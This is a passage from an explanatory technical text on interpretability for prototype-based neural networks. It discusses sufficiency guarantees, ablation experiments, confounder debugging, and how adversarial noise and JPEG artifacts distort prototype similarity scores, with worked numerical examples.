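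Even when a sum is exact, its terms may not show how each training example affected the prediction. This can happen even in a model with a single weight, such as the line f(x) = wx fitted to two points, (1, 2) and (2, 1). Training starts from w = 0, with half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.1. At each step, a point adds 0.1 × (target − prediction) × x to w.

| Step | w before | Push from (1, 2) | Push from (2, 1) | w after |
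|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.20 | 0.1 × 1 × 2 = 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.1 × 1.6 × 1 = 0.16 | 0.1 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.04 | 0.60 |

After two steps, the prediction at x = 3 is 1.8. The first point raised w by 0.36 and the second by 0.24, so their terms at x = 3 are 1.08 and 0.72, which add up to exactly 1.8.

The objection that the weights depend on the query does not apply to this example. The gradient of wx is x at every step, so the kernel is the product of the two inputs (3 × 1 and 3 × 2), and the weights are 0.36 and 0.12 for every query. Bell and colleagues cite linear regression with squared error as a case that does not reduce to a single kernel, because the loss slopes change during training. For a straight line, however, the reduction works because the kernel stays the same from step to step, so the weights of the steps can be added together.

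If we delete a point and train again for two steps, the prediction falls by less than that point's term. Without (1, 2), it falls by 0.84 to 0.96, although the term was 1.08. Without (2, 1), it falls by 0.66 to 1.14, although the term was 0.72. The terms overstate the effect of deletion because the remaining point partly makes up for the missing one. When (1, 2) is absent, the line rises less in the first step, so (2, 1) has a larger error in the second step and raises the line more.

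With longer training, the two kinds of credit come apart completely:

| Steps | Term of (1, 2) | Term of (2, 1) | Prediction at x = 3 | Drop without (1, 2) | Drop without (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.08 | 0.72 | 1.80 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 4.08 | −1.68 | 2.40 | 0.91 | −1.51 |
| 100 | 36.48 | −34.08 | 2.40 | 0.90 | −3.60 |

The prediction settles at 2.4, where w is 0.8 and the line passes below the first point and above the second. From then on, the two points push w equally in opposite directions. Each step adds 0.36 to the first point's term and subtracts 0.36 from the second's, so the prediction doesn't change. After 1,000 steps the terms are about 360 and −358. Retraining without (1, 2) would lower the prediction by only 0.9, though someone reading the sum would think the prediction depends enormously on that point.

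The terms correctly record how much each point contributed to the prediction during one training run. They do not measure influence, which also depends on how training on the remaining examples would have gone without that point. Domingos writes that, other things being equal, an example with a larger path kernel has more "influence" on the prediction, which is true if "influence" means the example's share of the sum.

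### One explanation, two penguins

A prototype network's sum has fewer terms, but people still rarely read them all. ProtoPNet's explanation for a bird photograph shows only a handful of its 2,000 scores. Soria, Chihani and colleagues investigate whether those few scores are enough to determine the prediction in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025).

Their example is a small network that tells emperor penguins from royal penguins with five prototypes. The names of the prototypes are for the reader's convenience, and the network neither receives nor produces them. The table gives the weights and the scores for two images:

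| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Score, image 1 | Score, image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total for emperor** | | | **47** | **137** |
| **Total for royal** | | | **115** | **115** |

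The network classifies image 1 as a royal penguin and image 2 as an emperor penguin. The highest-scoring prototype for both images is the royal beak, with a score of 8, so an explanation that shows only that prototype would be the same for both.

The explanation is true but incomplete. The royal beak did score 8 and add 80 points to the royal total. From the top k scores, a reader can infer that every other score is no higher than the lowest one shown, but here the omitted scores can still include two strong matches to emperor prototypes.

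### Explanations that guarantee the class

Soria and colleagues take their remedy from formal explainable AI, where researchers try to prove statements about a model's predictions. An abductive explanation is a set of input features that is sufficient for the prediction. For a photograph, it might be a set of pixels such that every image with those pixel values gets the same class, whatever the other pixels are. Proving this for a realistic network takes an extremely large amount of computation, and people have difficulty interpreting a scattered set of pixels.

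An abductive latent explanation (ALE) is a set of facts about one input's latent representation, rather than its pixels, such that every input for which those facts hold gets the same class. The facts are distances or similarity scores, such as the distance between a particular cell of the image and a particular prototype. An ALE is subset-minimal if, after dropping any one fact, the remaining facts no longer guarantee the class.

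To check a candidate, the algorithm computes the highest and lowest score each prototype could have, given the stated facts. It then constructs the worst case for the predicted class against each rival, giving a prototype its highest possible score if its weight favors the rival and its lowest if its weight favors the predicted class. If the predicted class still wins against every rival, the facts are sufficient. Because the last layer is a weighted sum, computing the worst case takes only arithmetic, not the computationally intensive theorem-proving software that pixel-level methods use.

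In image 1 of the penguin example, the top score was 8, for the royal beak. If the explanation lists only that fact, the three prototypes that favor the emperor could also score 8, and the crests could score 0. Emperor would then get 216 points and royal 120, so the check fails. Adding the next-highest score, 3 for the emperor's neck patch, completes the explanation of "royal penguin". Although this is a weak match to an emperor penguin, it helps because no unlisted prototype can then score above 3. The worst case becomes 81 points for emperor and 95 for royal, so the guarantee holds.

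This procedure, which adds scores from the top down until the check succeeds, is the simplest of the three that Soria and colleagues propose. The other two use geometry. The distances between prototypes are fixed once training ends, and the triangle inequality turns them into limits on distances that the explanation doesn't state. If z is a patch vector and p and q are prototypes, then

|d(z, p) − d(p, q)| ≤ d(z, q) ≤ d(z, p) + d(p, q)

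The triangle inequality is most useful when a patch is close to a prototype. Suppose a patch lies 0.1 from the royal beak, which lies 2 from the emperor beak. The patch must then lie between 1.9 and 2.1 from the emperor beak. With ProtoPNet's formula and ε = 0.0001, its score for the emperor beak is between 0.20 and 0.24, so its distance from one prototype nearly determines its score for the other. But if the patch lies 2 from the royal beak, its distance from the emperor beak could be anything from 0 to 4, and its score anything from 0.06 to the maximum of 9.2.

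The remaining method uses each stated distance as the radius of a sphere around a prototype, with the patch vector somewhere on its surface. Two such spheres meet in a smaller sphere, and the algorithm encloses it in the smallest possible ball. If two prototypes are 2 apart and the patch is 1.5 from each, the ball has a radius of about 1.12. Each further distance shrinks the ball or leaves its size unchanged. With the triangle method, an extra distance may not tighten any limit.

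For both geometric methods, the algorithm adds pairs of cells and prototypes until the guarantee holds, then removes every pair it can without losing the guarantee.

### How long the guaranteed explanations are

Soria and colleagues trained one ProtoPNet on each of seven image datasets, starting with ten prototypes per class, and measured the average number of facts in an explanation. For every dataset except CIFAR-10, they computed the geometric explanations for only five images per class.

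| Dataset | Top-down scores: correct predictions | Top-down scores: wrong predictions | Triangle pairs: correct predictions | Triangle pairs: wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 8.8 | none sampled | 6.2 | none sampled |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 36.9 | 61.9 | 6.6 | 19.4 |
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 867.6 | 940.8 | 276.7 | 394.3 |
| Oxford Flowers | 193.6 | 525.5 | 394.8 | 973.5 |
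| Oxford Pet | 67.9 | 122.8 | 748.9 | 18,130 |
| Stanford Cars | 12.3 | 140.6 | 992.1 | 31,633.6 |
| CUB200 (birds) | 217.0 | 352.0 | 670.9 | 98,000 |

The columns count different things. A top-down score is a prototype's best match over the whole image, so it is an upper limit on that prototype's match in every cell, while a triangle pair concerns only one cell. By either count, most of these explanations are far too long to read. For CIFAR-100, the top-down method needed nearly 90% of the network's 1,000 scores. For misclassified birds, the triangle method needed all 98,000 distances between cells and prototypes.

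The sphere method was worse on the datasets where it finished, with 675 pairs for the digits and 20.2 on average for CIFAR-10. On the four datasets with more detailed images, it exceeded the two-day time limit. The top-down method is fast. *Towards Abductive Latent Explanations*, a workshop paper on the same idea by Soria, Chihani and colleagues, reports 0.6 seconds per explanation for a different bird model, where each explanation needed 427 scores on average.

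From these averages, Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of ProtoPNet's original explanations are misleading for the models they trained, because ten scores are usually too few. The evidence supports a weaker claim, since an average of 12.3 for correctly classified cars is compatible with many explanations of ten scores or fewer. More importantly, failing the check does not prove that the same explanation fits a real image of another class. The worst case, like the second penguin image, is only a list of scores. The algorithm might construct it by having hundreds of rival prototypes all match exactly as well as the tenth-best one, and there may be no photograph that produces those scores. The workshop paper overlooks this when it infers from its results that such images exist.

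The long explanations therefore have two possible causes. The network may need many scores to determine the class, perhaps because prototypes of different species lie close together, as Soria and colleagues suggest. Or the limits may be so loose that the algorithm has to rule out combinations of scores that never occur. Their experiments don't distinguish between these causes. Explanations are consistently longer for wrong predictions, probably because the winning class tends to have a narrower lead, and Soria and colleagues propose using the length as a warning sign.

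### What sufficiency leaves open

An ordinary excerpt from a scoring sheet describes one photograph. An ALE also applies to every other image for which the stated facts hold, and it guarantees that no unlisted score could have reversed the decision. This is an improvement on listing the ten highest scores, which doesn't show whether the rest matter.

But we can know what is enough for a prediction without knowing what would change it. The guarantee for image 1 is based on the royal beak's score of 8. If only that score fell, the royal total would stay ahead until the score reached 1.2, where both totals would be 47. The ALE doesn't include this threshold, so a reader might conclude that the classification depends on a strong match to the royal beak, when a weak one would have been enough.

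The guarantee also covers only the steps after the encoder. The workshop paper says its explanations hold "under the assumption that" the encoder is a proper encoding of the image, and Soria and colleagues acknowledge that important steps in computing the scores stay hidden from the user. The proof takes the scores as given, so it would still hold if the royal beak's score of 8 came from the snow behind the bird's head.

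## Removing or editing terms of the score

Deleting a term in a similarity-scored model means setting one weight to zero and rerunning the last layer, without retraining or new photographs. The total always changes by the value of that term, so an informative experiment has to measure something else, such as whether the decision changes or whether the model does better on new data.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

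Researchers usually describe the effect of a removal with comprehensiveness and sufficiency, two of the faithfulness criteria that can rank the same explanations differently. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined them for explanations that mark the words behind a language model's answer. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its predicted class for a text x, let r be the marked words, and let x∖r be the text without them. Then

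comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

High comprehensiveness and (despite the name) low sufficiency count in the explanation's favor. If comprehensiveness is negative, the model became more confident after the words were removed, which counts against the explanation. Some explanations rank all the words instead of selecting a few, so DeYoung and colleagues also remove the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent in turn and average the results.

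The same formulas work for similarity terms. Suppose a classifier of film reviews has four terms for "positive", worth 2.0, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4 points, and three for "negative", worth 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4. The totals are 4 and 2, which softmax turns into a probability of 0.88 for "positive".

| Term for "positive" | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
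| 2.0 points | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| 0.4 points | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.28 |

The largest term gets a perfect sufficiency score although it supplies only half of the positive points. Keeping only that term also removes the two points for "negative", so the lead stays at two points. Sufficiency can look good because the experimenter has removed the opposing evidence.

Neither number means much without a baseline, so DeYoung and colleagues also ranked words at random. One of the rankings they tested used attention weights, which a network computes to decide how much each word counts. Like similarity scores, attention weights are quantities that the model itself uses. On a task of checking claims against source texts, the attention ranking had a comprehensiveness of 0.037, against 0.034 for the random ranking, and both had a sufficiency of 0.122. LIME, which builds a separate explanation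 from outside the model, did far better, with a comprehensiveness of 0.212 and a sufficiency of 0.014. Attention did beat the random ranking on film reviews (0.129 against 0.058), but nobody could have told from the attention weights alone that they would fail on the claim-checking task.

### Removing prototypes from a language classifier

*Proto-lm* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2023) applied these measures to prototypes. Its model encodes a text with a pretrained language model such as BERT, compares the resulting vector with several hundred or more prototypes, and adds up the weighted similarities for each class. Each prototype corresponds to the nearest training text of its class. The model is about as accurate as the ordinary classifier, with 93.6% against 93.2% on two-way sentiment classification using the smaller version of BERT.

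For each input, Xie and colleagues set the weights of the k% most similar prototypes to zero, with k at 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50. They also did the reverse, keeping only those prototypes, and then repeated both operations with the k% least similar. The four tasks were classifying sentiment into two grades, classifying it into five, deciding whether a sentence answers a question, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers measured confidence by the logit, the class total before softmax, and expressed each change as a fraction of the original logit.

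Their charts, averaged over the four tasks, show clear trends. Comprehensiveness rose as they removed more of the most similar prototypes, and sufficiency improved as they kept more of them. Removing the least similar prototypes changed little, while keeping only those prototypes eliminated most of the logit. Xie and colleagues take this as evidence that the prototypes influence the model's decisions and that the explanations are faithful.

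Most of this pattern follows from the last layer. Let T be the logit and S the sum of the removed terms. Since the logit is a plain sum,

comprehensiveness = S / T

sufficiency = (T − S) / T = 1 − comprehensiveness

In this version of the measures, the sufficiency score is always 1 minus the comprehensiveness score, so the sufficiency results cannot confirm the comprehensiveness results.

The direction of the change is also nearly guaranteed, because the test compares large terms with small ones. As in ProtoPNet, a prototype's weight starts positive for its own class and negative for the others, and training pulls each text toward prototypes of its own class. The most similar prototypes are therefore mostly large positive terms for the predicted class, and deleting them lowers its logit. The least similar prototypes contribute small terms, often with negative weights, so deleting them barely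 changes the logit or even raises it.

The size of the fall is informative, however, because it depends on how concentrated the sum is. Removing a random 10% of the prototypes lowers the logit by 10% on average, whatever the terms are. If removing the top 10% lowered it by 40%, a few prototypes would be supplying much of the total, and a reader would miss less by looking only at those. Xie and colleagues compare removing the top prototypes with removing the bottom ones and report no random removals, but on their measure the random baseline can be calculated without an experiment.

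Random removal controls only for concentration and doesn't test whether the prototypes mean what their training texts suggest. One could train the same model on shuffled labels and repeat the removals. If the curves were similar, they would reflect the last layer's arithmetic and be little evidence of what the prototypes had learned. A more demanding test would start from an interpretation of the prototypes. Someone who thinks a group of prototypes responds to praise for the acting could delete that group and predict that confidence will fall more for reviews praising the actors than for equally positive reviews praising the photography. The last layer's arithmetic doesn't guarantee this outcome, so the prediction could fail.

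### Keeping only a few prototypes

Measuring decisions instead of logits avoids part of the problem, since a class's logit can fall and still be the highest. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023) reports this measurement for networks trained on the 200 bird species. For each photograph, the researchers kept only the prototypes with the highest scores, from 1 to 100 of them, and checked whether the reduced network chose the same species as the full one, whether or not that species was correct.

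With ten prototypes, most decisions by the original ProtoPNet and a variant with deformable prototypes stayed the same. For ProtoPool, which shares prototypes between species, only 12% stayed the same with ten prototypes, and only 39% with 100 of its 202. In nearly nine out of ten cases, an explanation that shows ProtoPool's ten best matches therefore leaves out prototypes that the decision depended on.

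A plausible reason is that species share prototypes. If several species all use the ten prototypes that match best, those prototypes cannot separate them, and the choice depends on many weaker matches. Davoodi and colleagues show that explanations can be long even when a model needs few prototypes in total, as ProtoPool does (ProtoPNet has 2,000 for the same birds).

ProtoPNet's result need not conflict with the finding that ten scores are usually too few to guarantee its prediction. The guarantee required the prediction to stay the same whatever the omitted scores were. Davoodi and colleagues set them all to zero, and it is much easier for a prediction to stay the same under one particular replacement.

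While preparing these experiments, they found a case that limits what any such test can show. They had trained TesNet, a prototype network that pushes the prototypes within a class to be independent of one another, on seven groups of animals, including foxes, wolves and domestic cats. With one prototype per group, it classified about 88% of the images correctly, but the regions that matched a prototype looked very little like it.

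This network should do well on any measure of brevity. The sheet shows all seven prototypes, so it omits nothing decisive, and each class depends heavily on its single prototype. The pictures still mislead, because the network needs only relative similarity. Suppose an image's best patch lies at a squared distance of 10 from the fox prototype and 12 from the wolf prototype. ProtoPNet's formula would turn these distances into scores of about 0.095 and 0.080, both tiny on a scale that reaches 9.2. With equal weights, the network still favors fox over wolf, even if the image contains nothing like the patch in the fox prototype's picture.

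### Editing as a test of a diagnosis

Deleting a prototype is more informative when someone has first said what it stands for. For example, a person might decide that a prototype shows background and predict that the network will do better on photographs with a different background once it stops using that prototype. The architecture does not guarantee this improvement.

*Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) introduces ProtoPDebug, a procedure based on such judgments. A person looks at each prototype on the training images that activate it most (five in the bird experiments) and marks any prototype that responds to a confounder, something that appears with the class in the training data but isn't part of it. The program cuts the confounding patch out of the image and adds it to a forbidden list. It then trains the network further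 with a penalty based on how strongly the class's prototypes respond to forbidden patches. The person can also mark good patches, and a second penalty keeps the prototypes responsive to those. The cycle repeats until the person finds no more confounders.

In their first experiment, Bontempelli and colleagues added a confounder to the training photographs of three out of five bird species. They pasted a colored square at a random position in each photograph, using a different color for each species. The test photographs had no squares. An ordinary ProtoPNet learned the squares as prototypes and did badly on the test. After feedback on three examples, one for each color, ProtoPDebug matched a ProtoPNet trained on clean photographs. A rival method, IAIA-BL, penalizes prototypes for responding to pixels that a person has masked as irrelevant. It fell short of the ProtoPNet trained on clean photographs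 even with a mask for every training image. Bontempelli and colleagues attribute the difference to ProtoPDebug forbidding a square wherever it appears, while a mask applies to only one photograph.

This is good evidence for the reading "it used the square", since the experimenters knew what they had planted and the predicted improvement occurred. Results with real backgrounds were more mixed. For the second experiment, they chose five species for which backgrounds hurt performance most and tested the network on photographs with the backgrounds swapped between species. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines how many of a species' photographs the network finds with how often it is right when it names that species (1 is perfect). The average rose from 0.56 to 0.62. One species rose from 0.67 to 0.83, while another fell from 0.77 to 0.75. The original collection had only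 about 20 test photographs per species, so differences as small as that fall may be due to chance.

Correcting one confounder could also lead the network to rely on another. After it had unlearned the tree branches behind one species, it began using a chain that appeared in the same species' photographs, and the person had to forbid that too. Even in the experiment with planted squares, it occasionally used the water behind a bird, which nobody had put on the list. The first diagnosis can therefore be right without accuracy improving much.

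One experiment trained a network to recognize COVID-19 in chest X-rays, using 250 positive and 7,390 negative images in which the scanning procedure and written annotations were correlated with the diagnosis. The test images came from other collections. Over several rounds of correction, the F1 score rose from 0.26 to 0.54. This is a large gain, but the classifier was still poor. The person correcting the network also marked good regions for it to remember, which may explain some of the improvement. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of forbidding the confounders.

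None of these edits is a pure ablation, because further training changes the encoder as well as the prototypes. The encoder is trained too because, if someone only deletes the prototype for the blue square, the encoder still represents blue squares and another prototype can come to respond to them. Bontempelli and colleagues argue that systems which only remove or swap bad prototypes are prone to this relapse. But the extra training makes the result harder to interpret, because it might improve performance regardless of what the person forbids. A useful control would forbid a harmless patch, such as a piece of wing, for the same number of rounds. If that improved the results on new backgrounds just as much, the improvement would not support the diagnosis.

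### How ablation misleads

The most common mistake when deleting terms is to overlook redundancy. On the red-bellied woodpecker's scoring sheet, only deleting all three printed rows together reversed the decision, so someone who tested them one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. The same mistake is possible with Proto-lm. Its designers can choose how many prototypes each training text pulls toward itself, and as that number rises, more prototypes correspond to the same training text, so deleting one of them reveals little about how much the group matters.

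*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews the same difficulty inside language models. An attention head is one of many small units that pass information between words, and BERT has 144 of them. Researchers who removed them one at a time found that most contributed very little to performance. Kadem and Zheng point out that comprehensiveness and sufficiency assume that removing one component has the same effect whether or not another is present. That assumption fails when two heads do the same job, because each looks unimportant when removed alone even though the model needs at least one of them.

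Joint removal can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose one term adds 5 points to a class and another subtracts 5. Deleting both leaves the total unchanged, which suggests that neither matters, but deleting either one alone changes it by 5. Anyone can see this from the signs in a printed sum, but the encoder's components have no such labels, so an experimenter would have to try every combination. Ten components already have more than a thousand combinations.

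In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a small language model into simple pieces, about 10,000 of which ended up in use. They trained a second network to estimate which pieces matter for each word of a text (205 on average). Their method requires the output to stay the same when any combination of the unimportant pieces is removed. There are too many combinations to try them all, so they sampled some at random and also searched for the most damaging ones.

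The two kinds of test gave very different results. With random partial removals, the model's average loss in predicting the next word rose from 2.71 to 2.84. For the targeted removals, Bushnaq and colleagues used the KL divergence to measure how far the model's predictions had moved from the original. This measure, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 25.3 after 160. An explanation that survives random removals can therefore still depend on parts classed as unimportant. Bushnaq and colleagues add that complete resistance to such a search would not necessarily be desirable, so choosing the right number of steps requires judgment.

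The effect of removing a term also depends on what replaces it. Removal usually means setting the term to zero, which may be a value the model never produces. According to Kadem and Zheng, zeroing an attention head can create activations that never occur in normal operation, which later layers then have to process. Replacing the head's output with its average over a dataset reduces this problem.

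Prototype scores enter the last layer directly, so there are no later layers for a zero to disrupt. But a score of zero is still unusual. ProtoPNet's score reaches zero only at an infinite distance, and even a photograph with no woodpecker in it would contain some patch that resembles the head prototype a little. If an ordinary photograph scored 2, replacing the woodpecker's 6.499 with 2 would lower the species' total by 5.3 points, while deleting the term would lower it by 7.7. The first number measures the effect of replacing the match with an ordinary one, and the second measures the effect of removing the prototype. Someone who wants to know how much the bird's head helped probably wants the first.

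### From a fitted model to the people it imitates

Even a well-run ablation describes only the model, but researchers often want to understand what produced the data. Psychologists, for example, fit networks to people's choices hoping to learn how people choose. If such a network predicts almost as well without information about past rewards, that does not show that the people paid little attention to rewards.

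Hanbo Xie (2026; not the Xie of Proto-lm), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, tested that inference on artificial agents, because exactly how they choose is known. In the main task, an agent chose 200 times among four options whose payoffs drifted. A weight set how much the agent relied on the payoffs it had learned rather than on a tendency to repeat or avoid its last choice. At a weight of 1, only the learned payoffs counted. At each weight, Xie trained several networks on 1,000 agents and tested them on 250 new ones.

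For the ablation, each agent's record kept its choices but received the rewards of another agent. This is gentler than blanking the rewards out, since the inputs still look like rewards. The generating rule itself, with its true settings, received exactly the same altered records. Prediction loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability given to the choice the agent made, and blind guessing among four options scores 1.386. At a weight of 1, the losses were as follows:

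| Predictor | Loss with true rewards | Loss with swapped rewards | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating rule | 0.356 | 2.423 | 2.067 |
| LLaMA, a fine-tuned language model | 0.392 | 0.586 | 0.194 |
| GRU, a recurrent network | 0.412 | 0.870 | 0.458 |
| Transformer trained from scratch | 0.463 | 0.547 | 0.084 |

The agents' choices depended entirely on learned rewards, yet swapping the rewards barely affected the Transformer. This is likely because past choices contain information about past rewards, since an agent that stays with an option has probably been doing well there. A version of LLaMA trained without rewards still reached a loss of 0.475. Xie leaves open whether the networks infer the hidden rewards or use some other regularity in the choices.

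Part of the gap arises because the generating rule gives one option a probability of 0.925 and each of the others 0.025, so its loss rises by 3.6 whenever the swap moves the higher probability away from the option the agent chose. Xie therefore also compared the changes in probability option by option, which gives an error of zero for a predictor that responds exactly as the generating rule does. A simple reinforcement-learning model, with one learning rate for everyone, predicted worse than all three networks (a loss of 0.556) but had the lowest response error, at 0.407 compared with 0.501 to 0.592 for the networks.

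Simple models do not always respond more faithfully. In the second task, agents searched grids of 25 squares in which neighboring squares had similar payoffs. LLaMA predicted better than the simple model and also responded more faithfully, with an error of 0.368 against 0.487. The Transformer's loss again changed little, by 0.015, while the generating rule's rose by 1.504. Accuracy and fidelity of response are separate properties, so a researcher has to measure both.

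Xie advises calibrating an ablation before relying on it. The researcher simulates data from a known process, fits the model to the data, applies the same ablation to the model and the process, and compares the responses. Retraining without an input and altering that input in a finished model should count as separate tests, because they answer different questions. Calibration can expose a bad inference, but it cannot confirm that an inference about real people is correct, because nobody knows how they choose.

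The study used only one LLaMA fine-tuning run per condition and kept the agents' choices fixed after the swap, although a real agent with different rewards would soon have chosen differently. It shows that the inference can fail but has no data on how often it fails in published work.

The mistaken inference is just as easy to make with a prototype network, which, unlike these networks, predicts by similarity. Suppose such a network learns from radiologists' diagnoses, and deleting its prototypes for a tumor's ragged edge hardly changes its answers. The radiologists may still have relied on the edge, if the network can get the same information from the tumor's size or density.

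## Small changes to the input

Deleting prototypes does not test the encoder, so the next step is to change the photograph itself. The mildest changes are ones a person would barely notice, such as faint pixel noise or slight damage from file compression. If the scores measure the resemblance that people see, these changes should hardly affect the scores.

### The assumption behind "this looks like that"

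Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) state in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that ProtoPNet's explanations work only if the network rates two image patches as similar exactly when they look similar to a person. A reader judges by eye what the paired pictures have in common. This usually works between two people because they see resemblances for much the same reasons. If the network's scores had other causes, the reader would have to interpret the patch vectors directly, which nobody can do.

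The equivalence requires only that the network and people reach the same verdicts, but the argument also requires that they do so for the same reasons. A network that compared only color could agree with people about every pair in a collection where color and shape go together. So although agreement would not prove the explanations right, disagreement is enough to discredit them. Hoffmann and colleagues looked for cases where people see a similarity that the network does not, and for the reverse.

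### Matching a head to a stomach

For the first direction, they wanted patches that score as similar but look different. They trained three ProtoPNets on the 200 bird species, with ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-19 as encoders. They took a correctly classified test photograph and one of its best-matching prototypes, such as a head prototype that matched the bird's head. They then tried to add noise that would move the match somewhere absurd, such as the stomach. The noise could change each color value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and it covered only the patches involved.

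The noise had to make the following quantity as large as possible for the chosen prototype:

average score over the target cells − average score over the original cells

The search used projected gradient descent. The program computes how the quantity responds to each color value, moves every value 2 levels in the direction that raises the quantity, and brings any value more than 8 levels from the original back to that limit. It repeats this 40 times. Attackers normally use this method to make a network give a wrong answer, but the objective here doesn't involve the species.

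In the published examples, the head prototype matches the stomach with a score of 4 or more, which is very high for these networks. The photographs look unchanged to a person. The networks still classified all of them correctly, so someone who monitored only accuracy would not have noticed the mismatch.

To measure how often this works, Hoffmann and colleagues drew 200 correctly classified photographs at random and attacked the five best-matching prototypes of each. They counted a success if at least one of the five scored higher at the target than at its original place. The success rate was 99.5% with ResNet-18 and 93.0% with ResNet-34. This count is generous because only one prototype in five has to move, and the noise also lowers the score at the original place. The rates are therefore better evidence of how easily the best match can be moved than of how often a stomach can score as highly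 as a head.

### Whether worst-case noise matters

Optimized noise can change a score far more than random noise of the same strength. A region of 64 × 64 pixels has 12,288 color values. Suppose changing any one of them by one level raises or lowers a score by 0.0001, and the effects add up. If every value moves 8 levels up or down at random, most of the effects cancel and the score typically changes by about 0.09. If every value moves 8 levels in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 9.8. Real encoders are more complicated, but random noise from a grainy camera is unlikely to produce the stomach match.

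The argument that all neural networks have this weakness is a fair defense of ProtoPNet as a classifier. Hoffmann and colleagues agree that adversarial noise is a known problem. When they attacked the answers instead of the matches, their ordinarily trained networks got every test photograph wrong, so the explanations were no more fragile than the predictions. But the argument doesn't defend the explanations, because ProtoPNet's matches, unlike the internal vectors of an ordinary network, are offered as something people can check by eye.

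Deliberate attacks matter more where someone has a motive, as in elections. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) reports attacks, made without access to the model's parameters, on a prototype model trained on images of ballots. Judged by accuracy alone, the model was as vulnerable as ordinary networks. Some researchers had expected prototype models to be harder to attack because the attacker would also have to fake the explanation, but this protects a model only if someone looks at the explanations.

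The stomach experiment does not show how often odd matches occur between unaltered photographs. *Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) provides some evidence. Baniecki and Biecek used ProtoViT, a prototype network with a newer type of encoder called a vision transformer, and replaced its bird prototypes with the closest-matching patches from photographs of cars. After fine-tuning, the most accurate version still recognized 85.7% of the birds, compared with 87.2% before the replacement. In one case, a bird's eye matched a headlight with a score of 3.23 out of 4.

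These matches didn't involve pixel noise, so unnatural images can't explain them. But Baniecki and Biecek searched a large collection for the closest patches, and the fine-tuning could adjust the final weights to suit those patches. Some pairs also share a visible property, such as orange feathers and orange paint. A person shown the headlight would probably say the network was wrong about the eye, but it may have been comparing a simpler property that both patches have.

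### Half the species compressed

In the second experiment, which needed no attacker, Hoffmann and colleagues searched for patches that look alike to people but not to the network. JPEG compression makes image files smaller by discarding detail, and it leaves faint artifacts. The researchers picked 100 of the 200 species at random, compressed all the training photographs of those species to 20% quality and left the other photographs unchanged. Something similar could happen by accident when a dataset combines photographs from two sources.

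They then compared the scores of each test photograph from the compressed species with and without compression. In the published examples, the prototype that matched best on the compressed version scored much lower on the uncompressed one, although the two versions look almost the same. The scores changed by different proportions, and in the three photographs for which the paper plots the 75 highest scores, the top few prototypes generally lost their places in the ranking.

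The examples are ones where the effect appeared, and the paper gives no average fall in score. The accuracy figures cover the whole test set, however, and point the same way:

| Training photographs | Test photographs | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | Uncompressed | 75.8% | 79.6% | 76.4% |
| Half the species compressed | Same half compressed | 80.2% | 82.1% | 81.1% |
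| Half the species compressed | Uncompressed | 44.8% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Each photograph compressed half the time | Same half compressed | 74.7% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| Each photograph compressed half the time | Uncompressed | 76.3% | 77.7% | 76.3% |

When the photographs of half the species were compressed, the networks did better than those trained on clean photographs, probably because the compression artifacts narrowed the choice from 200 species to 100. On test photographs without the artifacts, accuracy fell by more than 30 points. The photographs of the other species were the same in both tests, so the whole loss came from the half that had been compressed. If the two halves had equal accuracy at first, accuracy on that half fell to between 9% and 18%.

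A reader of the explanation would not find out that compression artifacts affected the score. The scoring sheet for a compressed photograph shows the bird's head next to a stored head from another compressed photograph, with a high score, so the reader would naturally conclude that the model recognized the head. Both pictures contain the artifacts, but they are too faint to notice and the sheet has no entry for them. ProtoPDebug would not help much either, because it forbids individual patches and the artifacts cover the entire photograph.

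Compression adds artifacts and removes fine detail. The experiment doesn't separate these effects, so the networks may have responded to blocky patterns, missing feather texture or both. Either way, the cue was a property of the file, not the species.

### From an unstable score to a cue

Sensitivity analysis can show that a score is unstable, as in the first experiment, or that it tracks a hidden cue, as in the second. It is much harder to identify the cue that drove a particular prediction. The real head may have scored highly in the untouched photograph because of its red crown, but we can't determine that by showing that optimized noise can make a stomach score like a head.

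Suppose a head prototype scores 6 on a compressed photograph and 2 on the uncompressed version. Four points depended on the compression, but they may also have depended on the head. If a compressed photograph of a fence scored almost nothing, that would suggest the four points required both the compression artifacts and the head. The remaining two points could come from the crown, the bill or the background.

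A stable score can still depend on an irrelevant cue. If a woodpecker prototype responds to green foliage, its score will stay stable under faint noise because the foliage is still green. Testing whether the prototype relies on foliage takes a larger, more specific change, such as recoloring the foliage or covering that region of the image.

### Training for stable scores

Both problems have partial remedies. For the first, Hoffmann and colleagues used adversarial training, in which the network learns from images with harmful noise already added. It was not obvious that this would help, because the training protects the species prediction and not the location of a match.

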